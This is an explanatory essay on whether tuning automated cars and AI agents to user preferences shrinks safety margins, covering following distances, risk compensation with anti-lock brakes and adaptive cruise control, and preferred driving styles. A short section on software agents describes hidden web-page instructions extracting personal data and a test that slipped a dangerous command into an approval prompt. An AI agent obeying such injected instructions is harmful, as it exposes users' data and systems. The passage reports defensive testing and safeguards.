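# Can optimizing for user preference quietly erode safety margins in autonomous systems?

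## What are safety margins and preference signals?

A safety margin is the distance, time or number of checks left between normal operation and harm, such as the gap between two cars on a highway. At 30 meters per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph), a car with a two-second headway is 60 meters behind the car in front, and one with a one-second headway is 30 meters behind. On almost every trip, the car in front never brakes hard, so the shorter gap does no harm and the ride feels quicker.

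Companies increasingly design automated cars, and AI models that act on a user's behalf, around what users like. Someone who enjoys a brisker ride may rate it higher, complain less and keep using the product. If product decisions follow those reactions for long enough, following distances could shrink across a whole fleet without anyone deciding to accept more risk. They could also grow, since passengers who dislike close following send preference signals too.

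### Margins on the road

The missing 30 meters matter only in an emergency. Drivers take an average of 1.5 seconds to perceive, recognize and react to one, according to *New figures show Highway Code falls short on stopping distances*, by the British road safety charity Brake. The Transport Research Laboratory drew that figure from the academic literature at Brake's request. A car at 30 m/s covers 45 meters in that time. If both cars brake equally hard but the follower starts 1.5 seconds late, it loses 45 meters of its gap, so a 60-meter gap shrinks to 15 meters and a 30-meter gap ends in a collision. On a wet road, with both cars slowing at 5 m/s², the closing speed at impact would be 7.5 m/s, or 27 km/h.

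That wet-road figure comes from *Headway times and road safety* (2012), by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, which also explains the common advice to keep two seconds behind the vehicle ahead. The great majority of drivers can react within two seconds. That gap covers only the reaction, since stopping from 120 km/h on a wet road takes nearly eight seconds and more than 140 meters. The advice works because the vehicle ahead also needs a long stretch of road to stop. If that vehicle hits a stationary truck, it stops in a much shorter distance, and two seconds may be too few.

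Many drivers keep a shorter gap. SWOV reports that passenger cars on one Dutch highway averaged gaps of under one second once speeds reached about 90 km/h. *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026), a survey by the British motoring organization The AA, found that a third of drivers either do not know the two-second rule or ignore it. Experience rarely corrects them. The U.S. Department of Transportation put the American death rate in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99 per 100 million vehicle miles, and someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would need 10,000 years to drive 100 million miles. Lesser crashes are far more common, but still too rare for one driver to learn from. Following closely also gains little, since moving from two seconds to one behind the same car gets the driver home one second sooner.

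Time headway is the number of seconds between a vehicle and the one ahead, measured at a fixed point on the road. Green, in *Why Driving Performance Measures Are Sometimes Not Accurate*, notes that highway engineers usually measure it from front to front, while human-factors researchers measure from the leader's back to the follower's front. At 96 km/h, behind a car 4.7 meters long, a headway of 1.0 seconds by the second method is 1.17 seconds by the first. If the 60 and 30 meters above were measured front to front, they would include the leader's length and leave about 55 and 25 meters of clear road. Two studies whose headways differ by a sixth of a second may therefore have measured the same gap.

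Time to collision is the time until two vehicles hit each other if both keep their present speed and path. When one car follows another, it equals the gap divided by the closing speed. It is undefined when both cars travel at the same speed, however close they are. If the leader slows from 30 to 20 m/s, a follower still at 30 m/s has a time to collision of three seconds if the gap is 30 meters and six seconds if it is 60. Headway is therefore the safety margin a driver has before anything goes wrong, and time to collision measures how much of that margin remains afterwards.

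Speed is a margin too, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Braking at the same 5 m/s², a car needs 40 meters to stop from 20 m/s and 90 meters from 30 m/s. The driver's attention is also a margin, because it sets the reaction time that all the other calculations depend on.

Attention matters most in cars that do part of the driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Driver assistance here means Level 2: the car steers and controls its speed while a human must supervise. According to the chart in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), that person is driving even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's Model S manual, describes such a system, which can follow a route through city streets but requires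 the driver to stay ready to take over at all times. A cabin camera watches for inattention, and five "strikeouts" for ignored warnings suspend the feature for a week. A more comfortable system may make supervision feel unnecessary, which would shrink the safety margin the driver provides even as the car's own driving improves. Traffic researchers call a broader version of this behavioral adaptation, a change in how people behave after a safety measure or new technology arrives, which its designers did not intend.

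A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, with no human driver responsible for supervising it. This is Level 4 automation, and SAE (2021) gives a local driverless taxi as an example. The passenger can rate the ride but isn't responsible for catching the car's mistakes, so the whole safety margin has to come from headway, speed and the software.

### Margins in software

A software agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as editing files or sending messages, on a user's behalf. Its safety margins are mostly checks and limits. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes several for an agent that could browse the web, run code and read a user's files. OpenAI trained it to ask for confirmation before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. In tests, it asked before every financial transaction and before 91 percent of the relevant actions, a figure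 OpenAI considers an underestimate.

Other margins limited what the agent could reach. Its command-line tool could download images and certain datasets but had little other network access. OpenAI turned off the agent's memory at launch so that instructions hidden in a web page could not extract personal data from it. On sensitive sites such as a bank account, the agent paused when the user became inactive, much as a driver-assistance system reacts when the driver looks away. Testing before release is another margin because it catches failures before anyone is exposed to them. OpenAI manually tested the agent on eight tasks where it was likely to leak private data, and it passed all eight. OpenAI said it might revisit the pause and the limits on network access and memory. All three make the agent less convenient, so users' preferences could influence those decisions.

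Counting checks can overstate the safety margin, though. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked users by default to approve each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these prompts. A research vendor then ran an experiment for Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. An automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making that check the default, partly because users did not want interruptions.

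The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. But these limitations probably don't fully explain such a large difference. The company removed a check that users found annoying and, by its own evidence, ended up with a wider safety margin.

### What users like, and how a system learns it

A preference signal is any record of what users like: a rating, a comparison between two versions, a chosen setting, a takeover, a complaint or continued use. Some signals are ambiguous when counted together. A Tesla driver can take over by braking because the car is going too fast for comfort, or can press the accelerator because it is moving too slowly at a stop sign. The driver wants more caution in the first case and less in the second, but a plain count of interventions doesn't distinguish between them. A pedestrian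 at a crossing is a third party, someone exposed to the risk who gives no preference signal. Riders who give ratings may not notice a small rise in risk.

Preference tuning means changing a system, through machine learning or manual engineering changes, so that it scores better on these signals. For example, an engineer might shorten the default headway after complaints about sluggish following.

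Where training does the work, it often starts from comparisons. People see two responses, or take two rides, and pick the one they like better. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and recent papers such as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) still build on it:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(uA - uB)))

Here uA and uB are scores for how much people like A and B. If the scores are equal, each option wins half the time. A lead of one point gives A a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives it a 95 percent chance. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both doesn't change either option's chance of winning.

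A reward model is a separate model that learns from many such comparisons to predict the score u of a new response, as in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025). Developers then train the main model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), drops the separate scorer and trains the main model directly on the comparisons. This training makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to a fixed reference copy of the model. The method keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, and according to *TLRS-DPO* (2026) it has become the foundation of modern methods for training on preferences.

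In an invented example, riders compare two trips that differ only in headway, 2.0 seconds against 1.8, and 55 percent pick the shorter one. The formula then scores the shorter headway 0.2 points higher, so training pushes the system toward the smaller margin. The chance of a crash affects the score only if the riders noticed it and minded. If 55 percent had picked the longer headway, the same calculation would have pushed the system toward a larger margin, because the method reproduces the raters' preferences and has no bias of its own toward risk.

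### Three routes to a smaller margin

Users express a preference most plainly by picking a setting. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead, lets the driver choose between roughly 30 and 60 meters at the press of a button. Across the 11 car models in *openACC* (2020), a database of road and track tests, headway settings ranged from about 1 to 2.5 seconds. Tesla offers five speed profiles. The default, Sloth, stays under the speed limit, while Mad Max is the fastest and changes lanes often. The car keeps the selected profile for the next drive, although the driver's preference may have changed by then. Bärgman, Smith and Werneke (2015) found that drivers consistently accepted shorter time gaps when hurried, and a profile picked when late for work will still be on at the weekend unless the driver changes it. Users of software agents make similar choices. According to Anthropic,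 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

A company can also retune the product for everybody. In an earlier edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Standard was the default profile and drivers could set how far above the speed limit the car could go. Tesla later replaced the driver's control over maximum speed with the five profiles, as Larry's World's *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* describes, and the default is now the slowest of them. The menu also gained a faster option, so the net effect on safety margins depends on which profiles people use.

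Sometimes a retune causes problems for other road users. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) reviews research on adaptive cruise control and concludes that manufacturers put individual comfort and smooth driving first, which makes the systems slow to respond. Slow responses add up along a line of cars. In one experiment the paper describes, a 6 mph disturbance at the front of a line of eight vehicles had grown to 19 mph by the back, where the last car fell below the speed at which its cruise control could operate. The growth of the disturbance was measured, but the motive is inferred because manufacturers do not publish their controllers.

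The remaining route is that a model learns from feedback, through a reward model or direct preference optimization. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it produces more of what people preferred, which sets the following distance as a by-product, without an engineer having to choose it. Someone can look up the old and new values for a cruise control button or a default in a manual, but to find a change made by training, they have to think of measuring the following distance before and after.

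The routes can affect one another. The settings drivers choose can lead a company to change its default, and can also become training data for the next model.

### When a margin shrinks quietly

A safety margin shrinks quietly when no crash, complaint or explicit decision marks the change. Drift is a gradual loss of safety margin that nobody deliberately chose. Crashes are a poor warning sign. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) argues for studying near misses instead, because crashes are rare and random, and waiting for them means acting after the harm. Complaints are also a poor warning sign when users like the new behavior. And a team can make a decision that affects safety without treating it as one, for example by approving "smoother following" without discussing headway.

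By this standard, Anthropic's change of default was not quiet, because the company announced it, published its tests and let users switch back. But its experiment did find a quiet loss. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The prompts kept appearing throughout, so counting them would not have revealed the decline. Habit probably explains the decline better than preference does.

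## Do drivers trade safety for speed and comfort?

When a car or a road becomes safer, drivers often offset part of the improvement by going faster, following more closely or paying less attention. Gibson and Crooks predicted this in 1938. They argued that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because a driver soon learns how quickly the car can stop and goes back to leaving the same relative margin. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) quotes their prediction and reviews decades of relevant studies.

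This is called behavioral adaptation. The OECD's *Behavioural adaptations to changes in the road transport system* (1990) defined the term to include drivers becoming more careful as well. Risk compensation is the narrower idea that people take more risk because they feel safer.

The offset is the share of a device's expected safety gain that drivers cancel by changing how they drive. If engineers expect a device to cut deaths by 25 percent, but it cuts them by only 20 percent because people drive differently, the offset is a fifth. A device with an offset of 100 percent doesn't improve safety, and one with a higher offset makes driving more dangerous.

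The economist Sam Peltzman explained in 1975 why a rational driver would offset some of the benefit of a safety device. A device that makes crashes less deadly also makes driving fast less risky, so drivers can be expected to drive faster. They may still end up safer than before. Peltzman's model does not predict how much of the safety gain they will give up, so researchers have had to find out by watching drivers.

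### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning under hard braking so the driver can still steer. They did well in tests, and Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) examined whether drivers would cancel the benefit in ordinary traffic in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with and without the system. Otherwise, cautious drivers might have ended up in the cabs with anti-lock brakes and made the brakes look more effective than they were. The researchers collected crash data from 1981 to 1983, then studied acceleration, behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

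According to Vrolix, the cabs with anti-lock brakes crashed slightly more often, though the difference could have been due to chance. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. They also had more traffic conflicts, in which someone has to act quickly to avoid a collision. In another year of data from the same company, overall crash rates were again similar, but the cabs with anti-lock brakes had more crashes on slippery roads, where the system should help most.

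Counting crashes may overstate the offset, however. Evans points out in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the two groups had different kinds of crashes, and the ones the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they seemed to prevent. If so, the taxis with the brakes did less harm overall even though they crashed as often. But Vrolix reports no difference in severity in the further year of data, so the evidence is not firm.

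Sagberg and colleagues found a similar pattern in Norway in 1997. They filmed 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport and matched the video to questionnaires that the drivers filled in on arrival. Taxis with anti-lock brakes kept an average time headway of 2.2 seconds, against 2.8 seconds for the rest, which is 15 meters closer at 90 km/h. Both averages exceed the usual two-second advice. Speeds did not differ, perhaps because dense traffic kept everyone from driving as fast as they wanted. The study did not assign drivers to cars at random, so drivers who follow closely may have been more likely to have the system.

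Ordinary motorists may not react this way. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2002) reports a study in which NHTSA, the US road safety agency, lent people instrumented cars for two months, one with anti-lock brakes and one without. The brakes made no significant difference to speed, headway, steering or lane changes. The measurements were sensitive enough to detect the expected differences between age groups, but with only six cars to lend out, the study could have missed a small effect.

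What drivers know about their brakes may explain the disagreement. Mazzae and colleagues describe a national survey in which many drivers did not know what anti-lock brakes did, or even whether their own car had them. People can't deliberately trade away a safety gain they don't know about. In a Canadian test-track experiment with 81 people, participants drove faster through a curve and accelerated harder if they had been shown the extra control that anti-lock brakes gave them. Taxi drivers get much the same demonstration at work, and they have more to gain than most people from arriving early.

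Crash records are harder to interpret. Evans compared seven General Motors models from the last year without anti-lock brakes and the first year with them. On wet roads, the newer cars were 32 percent less likely to hit the vehicle ahead and 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind. Shorter stopping distances could explain the increase in rear impacts even if driving style didn't change, because they leave less room for the car behind to stop. Rollovers rose by about 39 percent as a share of crashes, but the standard error was 16 points.

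NHTSA's evaluation, *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009), found almost no net effect on fatal crashes, as Automotive Fleet (2009) reported. Cars with ABS hit fewer pedestrians and had fewer collisions on wet roads, but ran off the road more often. The overall crash rate fell by 6 percent in passenger cars and 8 percent in light trucks.

Faster driving is only one possible reason for the extra run-off-road crashes, so the result for fatal crashes does not prove a 100 percent offset. When a panicked driver brakes hard and swerves, a car with locked wheels slides straight on, but a car with anti-lock brakes follows the steering wheel, sometimes off the road. The NHTSA survey also found that drivers misread the feedback the brake pedal gives when the system activates, and some reacted in ways that could be dangerous. The Munich experiment remains the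 best evidence that behavior changed, because it measured driving as well as crashes.

### Adaptive cruise control

With adaptive cruise control, a driver chooses a speed in advance and the car holds it whenever the road ahead is clear. *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* (Monfort, Reagan and colleagues, 2022) reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and researchers from MIT. In the study, 40 drivers from the Boston area used a Volvo S90 or a Range Rover Evoque for about four weeks. The probability of speeding was 95 percent with adaptive cruise control and 77 percent in manual driving. It was 96 percent when the car also kept itself centered in the lane, a combination classed as Level 2 driver assistance.

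The difference between manual driving and adaptive cruise control was more visible in how often people sped than in how far they exceeded the limit. Monfort and colleagues reported that drivers who broke the limit exceeded it by an average of 6.1 mph in manual driving and 7.0 mph with adaptive cruise control.

Some of the difference may come from when people use the system. Drivers chose when to switch it on, and someone who already plans to drive at 70 mph for the next half hour has a good reason to use it. The controls may also contribute. IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) notes that both cars let drivers change the set speed in 5 mph steps with a button, which could lead them to exceed the limit by more than they would using the pedal. If so, some of the apparent preference for speed comes from drivers choosing round numbers.

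The study also left out how cruise control makes driving safer. At their default settings, these systems keep a longer gap than most people do, and they are designed to respond sooner when the vehicle ahead slows. IIHS cites insurance claims and other research suggesting that they may reduce crashes overall. The study found that drivers went faster with the systems on, but it did not analyze crashes, so it can't show how much of the safety benefit is lost to the extra speed.

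Other experiments found mixed effects on speed and headway. In one simulator study that Vrolix describes, people using adaptive cruise control drove faster and their shortest gaps became shorter. In another, speed and headway did not change, but four of the 12 drivers hit the vehicle ahead when the system failed. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) cites a 2014 study that also found no significant change in speed or headway.

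Effects on attention are more consistent. Rudin-Brown and Parker had 18 people follow a car around a closed track and press the brake whenever they noticed its brake lights. With adaptive cruise control on, they responded within a safe time about a third less often. A 2011 study found that drivers reacted late in critical situations even though they did no more secondary tasks than usual.

The British Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reviewed 59 studies of Level 2 systems and concluded that drivers using them were less attentive and less aware of their surroundings than when driving manually. Results on engagement and mental workload were mixed. Overtrust was associated with less monitoring and more phone use. In one survey of over 700 people, only 9 percent knew that Tesla's Autopilot could not reliably detect pedestrians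 at night.

For their own study, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed 60 Australian drivers. Many said they now relied on parking sensors and cameras, and some had trouble driving cars without them. Others said they felt more secure and had become less engaged in driving. Interviews can uncover changes that nobody thought to measure, but they cannot establish how common or large those changes are. The Department for Transport's review is also limited, because only five of its 59 studies followed drivers in everyday use over the long periods needed to observe adaptation as it develops. Drivers of Level 2 cars very probably give up some attention for comfort, but it is unknown how many crashes this causes.

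### What a few extra miles per hour cost

Speed is easier to convert into risk. The usual tool is the power model, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson derived from what happened to crashes after speed limits changed. For fatal crashes, it is:

fatal crashes after / fatal crashes before = (mean speed after / mean speed before)^4

If average speed rises from 65 to 70 mph, or about 8 percent, fatal crashes rise by about 35 percent. The ratio of the speeds is 1.077, and raising that to the fourth power gives 1.35. Nilsson used an exponent of 2 for all injury crashes, which would rise by about 16 percent. The exponent is larger for fatal crashes because speed makes crashes both more likely and more severe.

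An exponent of 4 is a reasonable estimate for highways but probably too high for towns. Rune Elvik, a Norwegian researcher who has re-estimated the model several times from published studies, put the exponent for fatal crashes in 2009 at about 4.1 on rural roads and freeways and 2.6 on urban roads, though the urban estimate has a wide range of uncertainty. On a highway, the 35 percent would become 25 percent with an exponent of 3 and 45 percent with an exponent of 5. Elvik later found that an exponential curve, in which each extra mile per hour raises risk by the same percentage, fits the data at least as well. The two curves give similar results for a 5 mph change but diverge far outside the range of the data.

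The model also describes the average speed of all the traffic on a road, so it is of little use for one car doing 70 among others doing 65. It doesn't account for anything else that changes along with speed, such as a cruise control that brakes earlier than a person would.

Using what it calls "a common formula," IIHS estimated that cruise control raised the risk of a fatal crash by about 10 percent for the drivers in its study. The estimate is for roads with a 55 mph limit, where speeders averaged about 8 mph over and cruise control added a little more than 1 mph. With an exponent of 4, going from 63 to 64 mph raises the risk by 6.5 percent, so 10 percent looks somewhat high. Even the lower figure is a measurable increase in risk from a change in speed that few drivers would notice.

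By the same arithmetic, drivers who speed up from 65 to 70 mph would cancel the benefit of a device that cuts fatal crashes by 25 percent. Seat belts reduce a front-seat occupant's chance of being killed by 40 to 50 percent, according to estimates that Vrolix cites. To cancel that through speed alone, drivers would have to go from 65 mph to roughly 74 to 77. A full offset is therefore plausible for a modest safety improvement but much less plausible for a large one.

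### What are drivers holding constant?

Whether to expect a full offset depends on why people speed up. The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a theory called risk homeostasis, in which drivers regulate risk much as a thermostat regulates temperature. In this theory, each driver has a target level of risk, compares it with the risk they perceive, and acts to close any gap. If safer brakes lower the perceived risk, the driver speeds up until it returns to the target. This implies that a country's long-run crash rate depends only on the risk its people will accept, and that safety equipment has no lasting effect on that rate unless it changes the target.

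Wilde's supporters often point to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply at first, then returned to their earlier level within about a year. This pattern fits Wilde's theory, since the switch made the roads feel dangerous until people got used to them. It also fits the simpler explanation that people take care with an unfamiliar task and relax once it becomes familiar.

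Ray Fuller argued that drivers regulate the difficulty of the task. A wide, empty road is easy, so they speed up until driving takes a comfortable amount of effort. In Heikki Summala's account, drivers keep enough time and space around the car to stay within a comfort zone, and react when a margin becomes uncomfortably small. They mostly do not monitor risk. Unlike Wilde's theory, neither ties behavior to the actual chance of a crash, so a driver can hold effort or comfort steady while the real danger rises or falls.

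In *What determines drivers' speed?*, Melman, Abbink and colleagues (2018) tested a measurable version of each idea in a driving simulator. For perceived risk, they measured the skin's electrical response. An early study near London had found that this response was unrelated to speed, as if drivers were keeping their tension constant. For difficulty, they asked drivers to rate their effort from 0 to 10 every 20 seconds. For safety margins, they calculated how long the car would take to cross the edge of its lane if the driver held the wheel and the speed steady.

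Twenty-four people drove along lanes of four widths at a fixed 90 km/h, at a fixed 130 km/h and at a speed they chose. If drivers adjust their speed to keep a measure steady, that measure should change with lane width when the speed is fixed and stay level when drivers choose their speed. A measure has to pass both tests, because one unrelated to driving would also pass the second.

| Lane width | Speed drivers chose | Time to lane edge at chosen speed | Time to lane edge at fixed 90 km/h |
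|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 92 km/h | 1.24 s | 1.15 s |
| 2.4 m | 124 km/h | 2.15 s | 2.77 s |
| 2.8 m | 135 km/h | 2.57 s | 3.76 s |
| 3.6 m | 148 km/h | 2.96 s | 4.88 s |

Drivers sped up when the lane widened, but none of the three explanations held up well. Skin response did not vary reliably with lane width even at fixed speeds. Effort and time to the lane edge did vary at fixed speeds, but they did not stay constant when drivers chose the speed. The widest lane still felt much easier than the narrowest and left much more time. On a scale where 1 is a perfect explanation and 0 is no better than random data, skin response scored 0.01, effort 0.06 and time to the lane edge 0.17. The number of steering reversals per second, which none of the three theories had proposed as a measure, scored highest at 0.43. People may drive about as fast as they can without having to steer much more often.

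The table also allows a rough estimate of the offset. At a fixed 90 km/h, moving from the narrowest lane to the widest added 3.7 seconds of margin. When people chose their own speed, it added 1.7 seconds, so they gave up slightly more than half of the gain by driving faster. Melman and colleagues calculate that they would have needed to drive at 350 to 800 km/h to cancel all of it. The estimate applies only to this margin, and the higher speed would make any crash worse. The participants were mostly students in no physical danger, which may have made them bolder than they would be on a road.

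### Do drivers cancel the whole gain?

Peltzman thought drivers had traded safety for speed and comfort. He examined American crash data from 1947 to 1972, when the government began to require seat belts, padded dashboards, energy-absorbing steering columns and other equipment. He concluded that the rules had not reduced the highway death rate, and that some of the deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians. In a 1984 study, Crandall and Graham extended the data to 1981 and added variables such as vehicle weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They also found signs of more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars.

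Seat-belt laws provide a better test, because they took effect on known dates and in some places before others. Evans and Graham compared all 50 American states from 1975 to 1987 and found that the laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8 percent. That was in line with what engineers had predicted, so changes in driving offset little of the benefit to people wearing belts. Evans and Graham therefore rejected Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, under which the reduction should eventually have disappeared.

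Seat belt laws may have increased the danger to people outside the car. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for something else, Evans and Graham estimated that deaths rose by 8.7 percent among pedestrians and 14.3 percent among cyclists. After Britain's law took effect in 1983, Harvey and Durbin found 23 percent fewer casualties among car drivers, but 7.8 percent more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4 percent more among cyclists. They did not attribute the increases to the law, because other things might have changed at the same time. A later British analysis found that adjusting for how much people drove removed part of the increase. Dulisse then criticized that analysis and put the rise in injured pedestrians and cyclists at 7 to 13 percent.

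This evidence deserves some caution, because Vrolix's section on seat belts is meant to summarize research that favors the offset. But even a small increase in speed would matter. With Elvik's urban exponent of 2.6, an increase in average speed from 30 to 31 mph would raise fatal crashes by nearly 9 percent. Belted drivers could easily speed up that much without noticing. Pedestrians would face the full added risk without any protection from the belt.

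Drivers also adapt to road lighting, but much of the safety benefit remains. Melman and colleagues cite evidence that drivers go faster on lit roads. Yet in Elvik's review of lighting evaluations, lighting a previously dark road cut fatal crashes in darkness by an average of 64 percent and injury crashes by 28 percent. Those figures come from real crashes, so they already include any safety lost to faster driving. About a fifth of the individual estimates showed an increase in crashes, which suggests that adaptation could offset more of the benefit in some places.

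Such results don't settle whether risk homeostasis is right, because if crashes fall and stay down, a supporter can say that the population's target level of risk must have fallen too. Elvik objects that Wilde never explained how people set that target or how anyone could measure it. Without an independent measurement, the theory is hard to test, since it can be made to fit almost any crash record. Its useful claim, that people respond to the danger they perceive, can hold even if their response offsets only part of a safety improvement.

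### When drivers spend the gain

The offset is usually partial, and its size depends heavily on the measure. Seat belts seem to have produced almost no offset for car occupants, while drivers in Melman's simulator used up about half of the extra margin from a wider lane. Anti-lock brakes come closest to a full offset, at least for fatal crashes, though changes in driving probably account for only part of that.

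Elvik suggested several conditions that make adaptation more likely, and they fit this pattern fairly well. Drivers have to notice the change and gain something by responding to it. Large changes have more effect than small ones. Drivers are also more likely to adapt if they were already compensating for the danger, as when people who slow down for a narrow road speed up after it is widened. They adapt more to equipment that prevents crashes than to equipment that protects them in a crash, because they can feel better brakes on an ordinary drive but not an airbag. The last condition has exceptions. Vrolix cites insurance data in which injury claims rose for many car models after airbags became standard, although the results varied from year to year.

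Drivers may be less likely to trade safety for speed when they don't notice the system protecting them. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, and on most trips it does nothing that the driver can feel. In a 2011 evaluation for NHTSA, Sivinski associated it with 23 percent fewer fatal crash involvements among passenger cars, whereas anti-lock brakes had almost no effect on them. This difference may only mean that stability control is better at preventing deadly crashes. But *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (Melman, de Winter and Abbink, 2017) cites studies in which drivers adapted more to a night-vision display, which they could see working, than to stability control.

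An experiment by Melman and colleagues suggests that designers can influence how much of a safety gain drivers offset by going faster. Twenty-four people drove a simulated car along a narrow lane between cones, with and without a system that gently turned the steering wheel toward the correct path. Continuous guidance helped them stay in the lane, but they also drove about 7 km/h faster. The researchers also tested a version that faded out between 125 and 130 km/h and one that intervened only when the car was about to stray from the middle of the lane. With either version, people kept to the lane better than they did unaided and did not drive significantly faster.

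## What driving style do people want from an automated car?

People may want an automated car to drive more slowly and leave more room than they do when they drive themselves. If so, preference tuning would tend to widen safety margins. But designers have mostly assumed that people want a car that drives as they do, a presumption that *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) describes as dominant but rarely stated. If that presumption is right, aggressive drivers would favor an aggressive car.

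### Their own style or a gentler one?

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested the presumption that people want an automated car to drive as they do. In a driving simulator, 15 students first drove a 9.6-mile track of expressway and city streets. At a later session, they rode as passengers through some of the same situations in four driving styles: defensive, aggressive, another student's and their own. The researchers had smoothed the replays and changed the scenery so that nobody would recognize their own driving. The students rated each ride for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to how they drove. The researchers also scored how defensive each style was, using measurements such as following distance and speed at intersections.

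On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. In each situation, 80 to 93 percent preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46 to 67 percent had misidentified it. A company that tuned its car to these ratings would have given it larger safety margins than one that copied the students' driving.

The preference was significant in only two of the four situations, though. In one of the others, where a slowing car forced a lane change, several students had left more room than the defensive car did but still liked the defensive car better. One, watching a replay of their own driving, complained that the car left too much room. The simulator also didn't move, which may have made speed harder to feel.

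Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found much the same in a simulator that moved. Fourteen people drove along a highway, then rode in automated mode and adjusted the car's style from a screen until they were happy with it. The automated drives were slower and smoother than their manual drives, with longer time headways. Some of that difference may come from the software, since a computer can hold a steady speed and lane position whatever settings the rider picks. Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues (2025), in *From Manual to Automated Driving*, avoided most of this problem by asking 28 people in a simulator to define the headway they wanted from adaptive cruise control. They generally wanted a longer one than they kept when driving themselves.

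Results from real roads are less clear. For *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics on Driving Style* (2023), Vasile, Seitz and colleagues drove 42 Mercedes-Benz employees along a German motorway in a defensive automated car, with a safety driver who took over for about a quarter of the time. The 19 who normally drove more aggressively than the car found it less comfortable than the others did (an average rating of 1.83 against 2.26, where 3 was best), but no less safe. Afterwards, 26 of the 42 named the car's style as one they would want.

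Vasile and colleagues also asked the participants to drive the way they wanted an automated car to drive. These demonstrations did not differ significantly from their normal driving. That could mean they wanted a car that drove as they did, or that people can't easily demonstrate how they want to be driven, as Basu and colleagues suspected. Nobody rode in a car that drove more aggressively than they did, so the study can't show whether anyone would have liked one.

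### The gaps drivers choose

A field test in California gives the strongest evidence that people will choose a small margin. In the test, reported in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Nowakowski, Shladover and colleagues, 2011), 16 members of the public commuted for about two weeks in a car with ordinary adaptive cruise control, which offered gaps of 1.1, 1.6 and 2.2 seconds. They then made four commutes in a second car with a cooperative system, which received data by radio from a lead car that the research team drove. The radio link let the system respond sooner, so it offered gaps of 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 seconds.

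With ordinary cruise control, drivers set an average following gap of 1.54 seconds, close to the 1.6 seconds they most often kept when driving manually. With the cooperative system, the average was 0.71 seconds, and drivers used the shortest setting, 0.6 seconds, more than 55 percent of the time. At 65 mph, that leaves about 57 feet (17 meters), according to *Preferred Following Distance and Performance in an Emergency Event*. The cooperative system returned to its longest setting each time it was switched on, so drivers had to shorten the gap deliberately.

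This looks like the behavioral adaptation that traffic researchers found with better brakes. The car responded faster, and drivers used the gain to follow more closely. The shorter gap may be safe while the radio link and the controller work, but it is less than half the average driver's reaction time, so the driver has little chance to step in if either fails.

The design of the test probably exaggerated the preference for short gaps. Drivers could not choose a gap longer than 1.1 seconds with the cooperative system, even if they had preferred 2.2 seconds before. A researcher also rode along on those trips. The system worked only behind the team's lead car, so some drivers may have stayed close to stop other cars from cutting in. Even so, only one of the 16 drivers mostly stayed at 1.1 seconds.

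The drivers' ratings afterwards did not match the settings they had used. The 14 who completed the final questionnaire gave the shortest gap an average comfort rating of 5.0 out of 7, and the two longest gaps 5.6. These differences were too small to rank the settings reliably, but they would have given a company no reason to shorten the gap, whereas usage alone might have led it to make 0.6 seconds the default. Each driver's rating may still have been consistent with their own usage. Ratings varied most for the shortest gap, as one would expect if some drivers loved it and others avoided it.

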